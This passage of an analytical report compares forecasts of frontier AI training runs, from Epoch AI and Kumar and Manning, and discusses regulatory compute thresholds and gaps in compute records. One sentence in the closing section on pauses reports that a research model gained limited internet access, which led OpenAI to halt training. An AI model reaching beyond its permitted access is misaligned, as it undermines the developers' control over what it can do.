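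Investment has a smaller effect, even though the 2030 figures differ by a factor of 33 between the lowest and highest scenarios. (The discussion of sensitivity gives a factor of about 300, which doesn't match the published values.) Once the frontier is far above a threshold, raising it further puts few additional models above that threshold. Price-performance and run duration matter least. The 2030 forecast therefore depends less on the best-understood inputs, which determine the largest run, than on a count whose trend is disputed and a histogram taken from past data.

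### Power and past data

The scenarios specify only the largest run, so the researchers also checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all the runs. They added up the compute of every model projected for a year, calculated how many of the best chips would be needed to perform it in that year, and multiplied by the power each chip draws. In the median scenario, all the runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one.

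Training then needs about 1 gigawatt in 2026, compared with 11 gigawatts for all AI data centers in 2024. By 2030 it needs around 50 gigawatts, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts Epoch AI expected AI to use worldwide. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which the researchers call plausible but unlikely. It requires up to \$13 trillion of hardware in total.

Earlier versions of the scenarios needed even more power, so the researchers cut the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 by a third in the median scenario, from roughly \$300 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, from roughly \$2 trillion. Because they adjusted the final figures to pass the check, passing it does not independently support those figures. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* does argue that growth in investment, chips and energy can continue until 2030, with the largest models requiring hundreds of billions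 of dollars.

The sampling itself also doesn't account for the limit on total compute, so drawing many large models doesn't make the others smaller. Kumar and Manning avoid this problem by starting with total compute and dividing it among models.

To test its projection model on past data, Epoch AI fitted it to records up to 2022 and predicted how many AI models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. With records only up to 2019, before GPT-3, they were off by 8.5. The researchers take this as some assurance that the projections to 2030 are roughly right.

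The test is limited because it extrapolated the trend in compute directly, which leaves the model's derivation of compute from investment untested. It also covers only one target year, and the results for the four thresholds are not independent, since a model above the highest threshold counts towards all four.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the errors. A Poisson count with mean $\mu$ differs from its mean by about $0.8\sqrt{\mu}$ on average, so chance would produce an average error of 5 if about 39 models passed each threshold. But in 2023 there were only 44 notable models of any size with known compute. Much of the error must therefore come from a wrong rate, so the differences between the scenarios are a better guide to the uncertainty than the random draws.

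### Why capability does not affect the rate

None of the six inputs depends on what AI systems can do. If a model released in 2026 turned out to be unexpectedly good at AI research, the projected number of models for 2027 would stay the same. Deleting a model from the simulation would not change later ones either. The projection therefore contains no feedback, and its counts accelerate only because the inputs grow.

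Feedback does appear in the reasons for choosing the scenarios. In the aggressive one, investment booms because AI progress accelerates. But the researchers built that boom into the investment path in advance, and the simulated AI models don't cause it. Epoch AI later listed substantial automation of research and development among the most credible reasons the trends to 2030 might change. A projection with fixed paths can represent such a change only if someone specifies a new path.

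The projection also leaves out algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI excludes it because estimates of its pace vary widely, from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 per year, and because there is little evidence about how it affects investment. Even the direction of the effect is unclear. If capability stops improving beyond some level of compute, better algorithms would bring that point closer, and investment might then slow. Otherwise, better algorithms make the next generation of models more valuable and could attract more investment. Epoch AI sees some historical support for this second possibility because algorithms have improved as spending on hardware has grown, though this pattern doesn't show which drove the other.

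Leaving out algorithms is reasonable when counting large training runs but is a bigger problem when counting frontier systems. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A count of models above that threshold misses these even if its compute trend is correct.

### A curve that levels off

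A very different forecast comes from almost the same kind of data. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modelled the running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They took the figures from Our World in Data, and Our World in Data's *Share of notable AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2024) draws on Epoch AI's database, so both forecasts appear to use the same records. Their curve is a sum of three S-shaped waves:

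$$L(t)=a_0+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{a_i}{1+e^{-(t-m_i)/w_i}}$$

Wave $i$ eventually adds $a_i$ systems and adds them fastest at date $m_i$, while $w_i$ describes how long the wave lasts. The constant $a_0$ is the starting level. The fitted waves have their midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024, and they add 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, respectively.

The slope of the curve is the rate of new systems. For a single wave, this rate peaks at $a_i/(4w_i)$, which for the third wave is about 96 systems a year in 2024. It then falls to about 65 in 2030 and 10 in 2040. Jin and colleagues conclude that the total in 2040 will be about twice that of 2023 and that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another. Their rate for 2030 is close to the 68 models in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, but in that scenario the yearly number is still rising.

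The three-wave curve explains 99.96% of the variation in the running total, against 94.5% for an exponential, and Jin and colleagues take this as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. But a curve with ten adjustable parameters has a large advantage over a simple exponential, and running totals are smooth enough for many flexible curves to fit them. The log-periodic power law, another curve in the paper, explains 99.95%. The two also score almost the same on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, at 168.6 and 168.9. In its usual form, the log-periodic power law describes growth that accelerates towards a critical date, as in a financial bubble. We therefore can't tell from the data up to 2023 whether the total will level off.

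The ceiling is especially uncertain because the data end before the midpoint of the third wave. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves for academia, industry and collaborations between them. These three curves add up to about 770 systems in 2023, the same as the curve for the total, but their ceilings add up to about 1,260, while the ceiling for the total is about 1,740. All three curves also pass their midpoints before 2023, while the curve for the total grows fastest in mid-2024. These results can't all be right if the three groups make up the total.

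Late recording could make the problem worse. If the database was still missing many systems from the last few years when the researchers downloaded it, the curve would appear to bend too early. They also found a similar midpoint, late 2024, in the number of AI papers on a large preprint website. The paper counts are a useful second source, but those data also stop in 2023, so their midpoint and ceiling are extrapolations too.

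The formula uses only the date, yet an S-shaped wave can also arise from feedback. If $x$ is the number of systems a wave has added so far and $a$ is its ceiling, the same curve satisfies

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{x}{w}\left(1-\frac{x}{a}\right)$$

At first, each existing system raises the rate by the same amount. As the total approaches the ceiling, the last factor reduces the rate towards zero. The same yearly totals could result from systems that help produce others until the opportunities run out, or from an outside trend in funding and interest with the same shape.

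## Kumar and Manning's forecast from the division of total compute

Kumar and Manning, of the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide projected total compute among models, whereas Epoch AI draws each model's size separately. Their April 2025 forecast runs to the end of 2028. They expect the number of new models above a fixed amount of compute to rise every year, while the number close in size to the largest run stays about the same.

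### Two thresholds in law

The forecast counts models above $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP because governments had written those figures into rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its provider extra duties, such as evaluating the model's risks and reporting serious incidents.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European Commission would gain powers on 2 August 2026 to demand access to frontier models, and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Whether the law covers 20 models or 200 matters a good deal for a unit of that size.

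The $10^{25}$ figure dates from 2023, and many people want to change it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

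The US Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the control on weights applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations if their developers kept the weights private. On 13 May 2025, less than three weeks after the date on Kumar and Manning's paper, the department announced that it would not enforce the framework.

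The framework remained formally in effect for another eighteen months. A May 2026 decision by Congress's audit office, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), still described it as legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the parts that the new rule removes. The forecast for $10^{26}$ FLOP is therefore still useful for estimating how many very large models to expect, but no longer for estimating how many the framework would control.

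Neither legal count would have matched the forecast exactly. The American control left out models with public weights, so the number of all models above $10^{26}$ FLOP is an upper limit on what it would have covered. The European count could be higher than the forecast, which includes only released models, because the AI Act may also cover models a company never releases (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

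### Dividing the compute

Kumar and Manning first project total compute, which in the median case grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 69-fold between 2025 and 2028. They then take only the part used to train released models, since companies also use compute for experiments and for answering users' requests. Finally, they divide that part among models of different sizes.

The last step uses a rule that they fitted to past models. Let $M$ be the compute of the year's largest training run. Models that each use $m$ FLOP or less together take a share

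$$F(m)=\left(\frac{m}{M}\right)^{k}$$

of the compute for released models, with $k$ between 0.9 and 1.1. If $k=1$, all the models up to a tenth of the largest run's size together use a tenth of the compute, and all those up to a hundredth of its size use a hundredth.

The rule gives sizes only relative to $M$, so the forecast also requires a value for $M$. Kumar and Manning calculate it as $M=sT$, where $T$ is the year's total compute for released models and $s$, the largest-model share, is the fraction of $T$ that goes into the largest model. For example, if $T$ is $10^{27}$ FLOP and $s$ is 0.2, the largest run uses $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP.

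The number of models at each size is the compute used at that size divided by the size. With $k=1$, models in the top order of magnitude, from $M/10$ to $M$, use 90% of the compute, and those in the next one down use 9%. The smaller models get a tenth of the compute but need a tenth as much each, so there are equally many of them. The table gives the counts that follow from the rule for a share of 0.158, the median that Kumar and Manning use for 2025 to 2028.

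| Compute relative to the largest run | Share of compute if $k=1$ | Models a year if $k=0.9$ | If $k=1$ | If $k=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 to 1 | 90% | 14.7 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| 1/100 to 1/10 | 9% | 18.6 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| 1/1,000 to 1/100 | 0.9% | 23.4 | 14.6 | 9.0 |

The exact value of $k$ makes almost no difference near the frontier but a large difference for smaller models. If $k$ is 1 or less, the rule implies infinitely many tiny models, so it can't describe models of every size. This matters little when forecasting the largest ones.

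### The forecast

Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above $10^{26}$ (90% intervals). The paper's ICML workshop version gives medians of 165 and 81. These totals are cumulative, and each year adds more models than the year before.

By contrast, the number of models each year that come within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date shows no clear trend from 2025 to 2028. The median forecast is 14 to 16 a year.

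As in Epoch AI's projection, most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs. A Poisson count with a mean of 81 would fall between about 66 and 96 nine times out of ten, much narrower than the forecast's range of 45 to 148. The upper limit is about 1.8 times the median, and the median is about 1.8 times the lower limit, as one would expect when the main uncertainties multiply the result instead of adding to it.

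### Why only one of the counts grows

The contrast follows from the rule in a few lines. The derivation below is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's rule with $k=1$. Models with sizes between $m$ and $m+dm$ use a share $dm/M$ of the total $T$, which is $T\,dm/M$ FLOP. Each of them uses $m$ FLOP, so their number is

$$\frac{T}{M}\,\frac{dm}{m}=\frac{1}{s}\,\frac{dm}{m}$$

because $T/M=1/s$. Adding up all sizes from $M/10$ to $M$ gives the yearly number within one order of magnitude of the largest run:

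$$N_{\text{rel}}=\frac{1}{s}\int_{M/10}^{M}\frac{dm}{m}=\frac{\ln 10}{s}\approx\frac{2.3}{s}$$

The number of models within a tenth of the largest run's size doesn't depend on total compute. If total compute grows tenfold and the largest run's share stays the same, every model becomes ten times larger, and so does the size needed to come within a tenth of the largest.

For a fixed threshold $H$ below $M$, the sum starts at $H$ instead:

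$$N_H=\frac{1}{s}\int_{H}^{M}\frac{dm}{m}=\frac{\ln(M/H)}{s}$$

This number rises with $M$. If $M$ grows by a constant factor $g$ each year, $\ln(M/H)$ grows by $\ln g$. The yearly count of new models therefore rises by a constant $(\ln g)/s$ each year, and the running total rises roughly with the square of time. With $g=4.1$ and $s=0.158$, each year brings about nine more new models than the last.

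Here is what the formulas give if the largest run of 2025 uses $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP and later ones grow 4.1-fold a year.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above $10^{25}$ | New models above $10^{26}$ | Within one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.0\times10^{26}$ | 21.5 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| 2026 | $1.2\times10^{27}$ | 30.5 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 2027 | $5.0\times10^{27}$ | 39.4 | 24.8 | 14.6 |
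| 2028 | $2.1\times10^{28}$ | 48.3 | 33.7 | 14.6 |

The starting value of $3\times10^{26}$ makes the total above $10^{26}$ FLOP equal the paper's median of 81, so that match is no test of the formula. But the value itself is reasonable, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is $4.6\times10^{26}$. The gap between the paper's two medians also makes sense. The formula puts 58 new models between the two thresholds over the four years. The medians differ by 84, which would leave about 26 models that passed $10^{25}$ FLOP before 2025. (Medians don't subtract exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

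Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP a year earlier, by the start of 2028. The forecasts differ partly because Epoch AI lets the total number of models grow exponentially.

A larger share has two opposing effects on a fixed-threshold count. It makes the largest run bigger, which brings more of the distribution above the threshold, but it also leaves less compute for other models. In the example for 2025, these effects nearly cancel. With total compute unchanged, halving the share gives 5.1 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP and doubling it gives 5.7, instead of 7.0. By 2028 the second effect dominates, and halving the share gives 59 models while doubling it gives 19, instead of 34.

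Errors in total compute have a limited effect on the forecast counts. If the forecast allocated twice the correct amount of compute to released models every year, it would overestimate the yearly count above a fixed threshold by $\ln 2/s$, or about four models, as long as the largest run stays above the threshold. The relative count would not change.

### Checking the rule against past years

In 2023 the largest model took about 37% of the compute for released models. The formula then gives $2.3/0.37$, or about 6 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run. The data in Kumar and Manning's paper include 11 such models.

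That is a large error for a formula with only one input. If such counts follow a Poisson distribution, a mean of 6.2 would produce 11 or more only about 5% of the time. The error seems to arise because the formula spreads models evenly on a logarithmic scale. At a share of 0.37, total compute is 2.7 times that of the largest run, which leaves 1.7 times for all the other models. If both figures cover the same models, the other ten in the group used on average at most 17% as much compute as the largest, so they must have been crowded near the bottom of the range. Timing may also matter. The formula uses one largest run for the whole year, but the largest run to date can change during the year, and a model released before the change needs less compute to be counted.

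Kumar and Manning tested their full model with a retrodiction, running it on the years 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the record. They drew the share at random from a uniform distribution with a median of 27.5% instead of using each year's actual share. At that median, the formula gives 8.4 models within one order of magnitude. The retrodiction gives 9, compared with the 11 recorded for 2023.

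An error of two models could easily be due to chance. But the result provides little evidence about the projection of total compute, because the total cancels out of the relative count. It tests the assumed share and the rule for dividing compute, and that rule came from past models, probably including some from the same years. Testing the projected total requires counts of models above fixed thresholds.

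The forecast for 2025 to 2028 uses a different distribution for the share, with a median of 15.8%. The formula then gives 14.6 models a year, in line with the paper's 14 to 16. If Kumar and Manning had kept the median of 27.5%, the forecast would have been about 8, or about 6 with the share seen in 2023. The rise from 9 models in the retrodiction to about 15 in the forecast therefore comes entirely from the assumption about the share, not from growth in compute.

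This can happen without any change in the range of possible shares. The median of shares between 5% and 50% is 27.5% if all values are equally likely, but 15.8% if they are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, where a share between 5% and 10% is as probable as one between 25% and 50%. A logarithmic scale is a natural choice for a quantity that might be off by a factor of several, but the data on past models don't obviously require it. The median forecast is steady, but the yearly number of models near the frontier runs from about 5 to 46 across the full range of shares.

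### Fixed and relative thresholds

A regulator that keeps a fixed threshold will have more new models to supervise each year as long as the largest runs keep growing. Raising the threshold helps only for a while. In the example above, moving it from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP removes about 15 new models a year. But the count rises by nine a year, so it is back at its old level after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4.1}\approx 1.6\text{ years}$$

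or about 20 months. To hold the yearly number steady, the Commission would have to raise the threshold 4.1-fold every year, which amounts to a relative threshold.

A threshold of one tenth of the largest run would keep the number of new models above it steady under the same assumptions, but a model's legal status would depend on what other companies do. If the largest runs kept growing 4.1-fold a year, a model that set the record would fall below the threshold after the same 20 months, even though it would be no safer than before. A company planning a training run would know a fixed threshold in advance, but with a relative one it couldn't be sure whether its model would qualify, because a rival might finish a larger run first.

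The count above a fixed threshold can rise just because training runs get larger. The relative count removes that effect. In that respect, it is closer to the rate at which companies produce systems at the frontier of their time, and of the two counts, only it could plausibly be stationary.

But removing the growth in size also hides some kinds of acceleration. Suppose better AI systems bring in so much revenue that total compute grows tenfold in a year instead of fourfold. If the largest-model share stays the same, the relative count doesn't change. If one company takes the lead and spends the money on a single enormous training run, the share rises and the relative count falls, even though AI progress has sped up. So the relative count can stay steady despite strong feedback from existing systems to new ones.

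### The share as a premise

The relative count in the forecast is stable because Kumar and Manning assume the same distribution of shares every year and a fixed rule for dividing the remaining compute. Growth in compute does not guarantee that this distribution stays the same, because the largest model's share depends on competition. If five companies each train one equally large model and nobody else trains anything significant, that share is 20%. It falls if more companies keep up with the leader, and rises if the cost of the largest runs forces some of them out. A fall from 20% to 15% would raise the number of models trained near the frontier each year from about 12 to 15, and a rise to 40% would cut it to 6.

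Testing the premise by measuring the share each year requires the compute of every large released model, including those whose developers disclose nothing. Leaving out large models makes the total too small and the measured share too high. Counting the models within a tenth of the largest run is easier, since a rough estimate is often enough to tell whether a model qualifies. The count also tests the rule itself. There were 11 such models in 2023, so the number near the frontier can be well above what the share alone implies.

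## The recorded count of large training runs

In April 2024 Epoch AI published a list of every model it could find above $10^{23}$ FLOP, a scale that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to reach. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, counted 81. DeepMind published the first two, the Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. Two more followed in 2020, then 21 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, and the remaining 14 date from 2021 and the first three months of 2024. (The article's summary gives 11 for 2020, but its main text says two and names Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3.)

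Kumar and Manning put the number of public models above $10^{25}$ FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, and a list Epoch AI compiled around the middle of that year has 33. Two of the 33 are also above $10^{26}$ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The table sorts the 33 models by announcement year.

| Threshold | New models | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 2 in 2020, 21 in 2022, 42 in 2023 | 81 in March 2024 |
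| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 4 in 2023, 17 in 2024, 12 in the first half of 2025 | 33 in mid-2025 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 2 in the first half of 2025 | 2 in mid-2025 |

All three counts rise, partly because training runs get larger. How quickly they rise also depends on which models qualify. Besides the 81 confirmed models, Rahman and colleagues listed 86 that might have passed $10^{23}$ FLOP but lacked confirmed training details. Of the 324 or more that Epoch AI knew of in spring 2025, 156 were notable, including the 84 with compute estimates. In about a year, the total had quadrupled relative to the 81 confirmed models, but had not quite doubled relative to all 167 candidates. Comparing the 81 with the 84 would show almost no growth. None of these comparisons uses the same inclusion rule at both dates.

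### Estimating compute that companies do not disclose

Epoch AI marks nine of its 33 estimates above $10^{25}$ FLOP as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, only an argument that the model probably exceeded the threshold. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't confidently rule them out.

The best estimates come from the size of the model and of its training data. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (a number that the model learns) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

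$$6\times(4.05\times10^{11})\times(1.56\times10^{13})\approx3.8\times10^{25}\text{ FLOP}$$

If a developer discloses its hardware, analysts estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Sometimes the only evidence is a remark about cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI infers that training used between $1.1\times10^{25}$ and $1.0\times10^{26}$ FLOP, and it lists the model at $3.4\times10^{25}$.

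For many closed models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. Using models whose compute it knows, it fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that relates score to compute. It then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each benchmark and takes the median. To test the method, the researchers left out each model with known compute in turn and estimated its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

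An error of that size can move a model across a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used $7.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP, but the estimate from its test scores is $1.5\times10^{25}$, so a count based on scores would wrongly place it above $10^{25}$. The database's labels allow for larger errors. According to Epoch AI, a "confident" record is accurate within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30.

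Such errors inflate counts near the frontier even if estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Suppose that 12 models really used $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP and three used $2\times10^{26}$, and that each estimate is equally likely to be right, three times too high or three times too low. On average, four of the smaller models will appear above $10^{26}$ and one of the larger ones will appear below it, giving a count of 6 instead of 3. This happens because more models lie just below a high threshold than above it, so more can be wrongly counted as above it than as below it.

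### What the record leaves out

Of the 70 notable base models in 2023, 44 have compute estimates. Since 2010, the total number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year, while the number with compute estimates has grown by 18% a year. If both trends are right, the share with an estimate roughly doubled between 2010 and 2023, and about a third of the growth in the number with estimates came from better documentation rather than more models.

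Documentation has since become worse for the models that matter most. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database had no compute figure, and that many of these were the newest leading models. The database's notability rules, by contrast, mostly delay the recording of small models.

The recorded count omits models that companies have not disclosed. Along with its compute disclosure, Anthropic published a chart of its models' pretraining loss, the error a base model makes in predicting text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, the chart includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. OpenAI had charted one of its own unreleased models two weeks earlier. No public count could have included these four models before the companies revealed them.

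The four models may not have come from four new training runs. The August model had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, so it could be an earlier version of the same system. If so, the public record counts the systems correctly but gives this one the wrong date.

Failed runs also go unrecorded unless a company mentions them. Unfinished runs are sometimes recorded. For example, Epoch AI's 33 models include Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced while still training it. Failed runs should count in a theory of how often companies attempt a new frontier system, but probably not in a theory of how existing systems help to build new ones, since a failed run produces nothing that can help.

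Tuned variants cause the opposite error, overcounting. Epoch AI tries to count each base only once, as with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but outsiders often can't tell which releases share a base. It lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, and does the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Loss figures the companies published in late 2026 suggest some double counting. GPT-4o and o1 both have losses of about 0.904, o3 has 0.902, and the two Claude models both have 0.279. Equal losses don't prove that two models share a base, but if these do, two or three of the 33 entries are not new training runs.

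### How a constant rate can appear to rise or fall

Epoch AI attributes the fall since 2021 in the number of recorded notable models to late recording. A copy of its database from a year earlier also showed a decline, but that decline began in an earlier year. A real decline would start in the same year in both copies. Kumar and Manning also left 2024 out of their data because of late recording.

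Suppose companies release 40 notable models every year, and a database contains 40% of a year's models by the end of that year, 70% a year later, 90% after two years and all after three. The second column below shows what an analyst would find at the end of year 6.

Suppose instead that there is no delay, but the search for models improves. The compilers find a quarter of the models from year 1, when they know of few sources, and all of those from year 6. They never go back to fill in the gaps. The third column shows this case, and the last column combines it with the delay.

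| Year | Delay only | Improving search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 36 | 28 | 25 |
| 5 | 28 | 34 | 24 |
| 6 | 16 | 40 | 16 |

If training runs are recorded after a delay, a constant rate appears to collapse from year 4 onwards. An analyst looking a year earlier would have seen the same collapse start in year 3. If the search for runs improves over time, the same constant rate appears to quadruple. Together, the two effects make the rate appear to rise sharply and then collapse, and an S-shaped curve would fit the running total very well.

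Random variation doesn't hide these patterns. If the true number is a Poisson count with a mean of 40 and each model has the same chance of being in the database by a given age, the recorded count is also Poisson, by the thinning rule. The recorded count for year 6 has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. A statistical test that ignored the delay would therefore wrongly reject a constant rate with great confidence.

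Anyone who knows the delay can correct for it. Dividing the 16 models recorded for year 6 by 40%, the share recorded so far, gives 40 again, with a standard deviation of 10. Old copies of the database provide these percentages because they show how much each year's count later grew. Improving coverage is harder to correct for, because there is no record of the models that nobody found. Rahman and colleagues searched the web in 15 languages besides English and found many unfamiliar models through the Chinese search engine Baidu. Part of the growth in recorded Chinese models may reflect searches like these.

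### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP and said that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said some had used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

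The direction of the error makes sense because any estimate from test scores assumes that the new model uses compute about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. If a developer has found a way to get the same score with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to relatively efficient models. It also declined to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from scores because that model was newer than the others. But at the pace of algorithmic improvement Epoch AI cites, a model released one year after the reference models would appear to have used 1.8 to 5.3 times as much compute as it did.

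Kaplan gave no figure for any individual model, so nobody can correct the public list entry by entry. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that several models in the Opus series are below $10^{26}$ FLOP, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above it. Nesov had estimated $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, but now considers a figure about four times lower. A factor of two in that revision comes from assuming that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. The same chips perform at least twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the FLOP figure can be off by a factor of two even if the hardware estimate is correct.

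Kumar and Manning's rule gives a rough estimate of the possible effect. If every model's true compute is lower than its estimate by a factor $f$, the yearly count above a fixed threshold falls by $(\ln f)/s$, where $s$ is the largest-model share. The table applies this to the earlier example for 2026, with $s = 0.158$.

| True compute | New models above $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026 | New models above $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 |
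|---|---|---|
| Equal to the estimate | 30.5 | 15.9 |
| Half the estimate | 26.1 | 11.5 |
| A quarter of the estimate | 21.7 | 7.1 |

If the compute estimates were four times too high, the count above $10^{26}$ FLOP would fall by more than half, but the count above $10^{25}$ would fall by less than a third. These are worst cases for the industry as a whole, since only Anthropic has said that estimates for its models were too high. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, the estimates for competitors' models may be closer to the truth.

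Like a fixed compute threshold, a relative one would miss some of the systems that advanced the frontier in capability. Our World in Data's largest estimate is about $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A tenth of that is $9.4\times10^{25}$, so by late 2026 the rule "within one order of magnitude of the largest run" had almost the same cut-off as the fixed threshold of $10^{26}$. Nearly every model that Kaplan's statement places below one of these thresholds is also below the other.

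Kaplan goes further and argues that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. These claims are consistent because a model's capability now depends less on the size of its own training run, while how often a company can produce better systems may depend on its total compute as much as ever. If better algorithms make each run smaller, the same chips can train more systems, so the rate of new systems could rise while the number of runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP falls.

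### The 2025 forecasts so far

Nobody yet knows how many models had passed $10^{26}$ FLOP by the end of 2026, because many leading models have no compute figure. Epoch AI's median projection for that date was about 30, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. The example fitted to Kumar and Manning's median implies about 23.

The public record gives a rough lower limit on the number of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Our World in Data reports that the seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is not among them. If Epoch AI still lists Opus 4 at $1.5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, the seven must each have an estimate at least that high, which makes at least eight recorded models above the threshold. If half of all such models had no estimate, the true number would be around 16 or higher, and the missing share could well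 exceed half among the newest leading models.

The evidence now points to a total below Epoch AI's median of 30, though not clearly below Kumar and Manning's path. Kaplan's disclosure removes most of the undocumented models that it was reasonable to count as large before December 2026, particularly those from a year of Claude releases.

The largest known training run is a better test because it requires only one estimate. Grok-3 used about $4.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP in February 2025. A 2026 Epoch AI summary still lists Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$, as the largest known run. GPT-6 Astra then raised the record to $9.4\times10^{26}$. The maximum thus doubled in 19 months, a growth factor of about 1.6 per year. Epoch AI's median scenario assumed a factor of 4.6 per year, which would have brought the largest run to about $5\times10^{27}$ by September 2026, more than five times the recorded figure.

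The record may be missing a larger run that a company didn't disclose. But if the figure is right, the expected count is considerably lower, because a model then needs 11% of the largest run's compute to pass $10^{26}$ FLOP instead of 2%. Kumar and Manning's forecast is closer to the figure. The example fitted to it has a largest run of $1.2\times10^{27}$ FLOP in 2026, about 30% above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

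An earlier extrapolation had a similar but smaller error. Rahman and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that the top models would pass $10^{26}$ FLOP that year if compute kept growing fourfold annually. The first model known to have done so, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

### Pauses

Neither forecast accounts for a company deciding to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). On 30 November Lotz (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed training. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from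 November to January (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He attributed the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted it.

A rate that rises smoothly with investment gives about the same expected number of new runs for the weeks of a pause as for the weeks around them. This makes little difference to a yearly total. If four companies each start three runs a year on average, a six-week pause at one of them lowers the expected total by about 0.35 runs, while the total's standard deviation is about 3.5. Anthropic's delay also moves a run from 2026 to 2027 rather than removing it, so the 2026 count falls by one and the 2027 count rises by one.

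The delay may not show up in releases for some months, because Anthropic was already using stronger models internally. OpenAI's August pause, by contrast, affected reinforcement learning, so it could have delayed a release without delaying any new base model.

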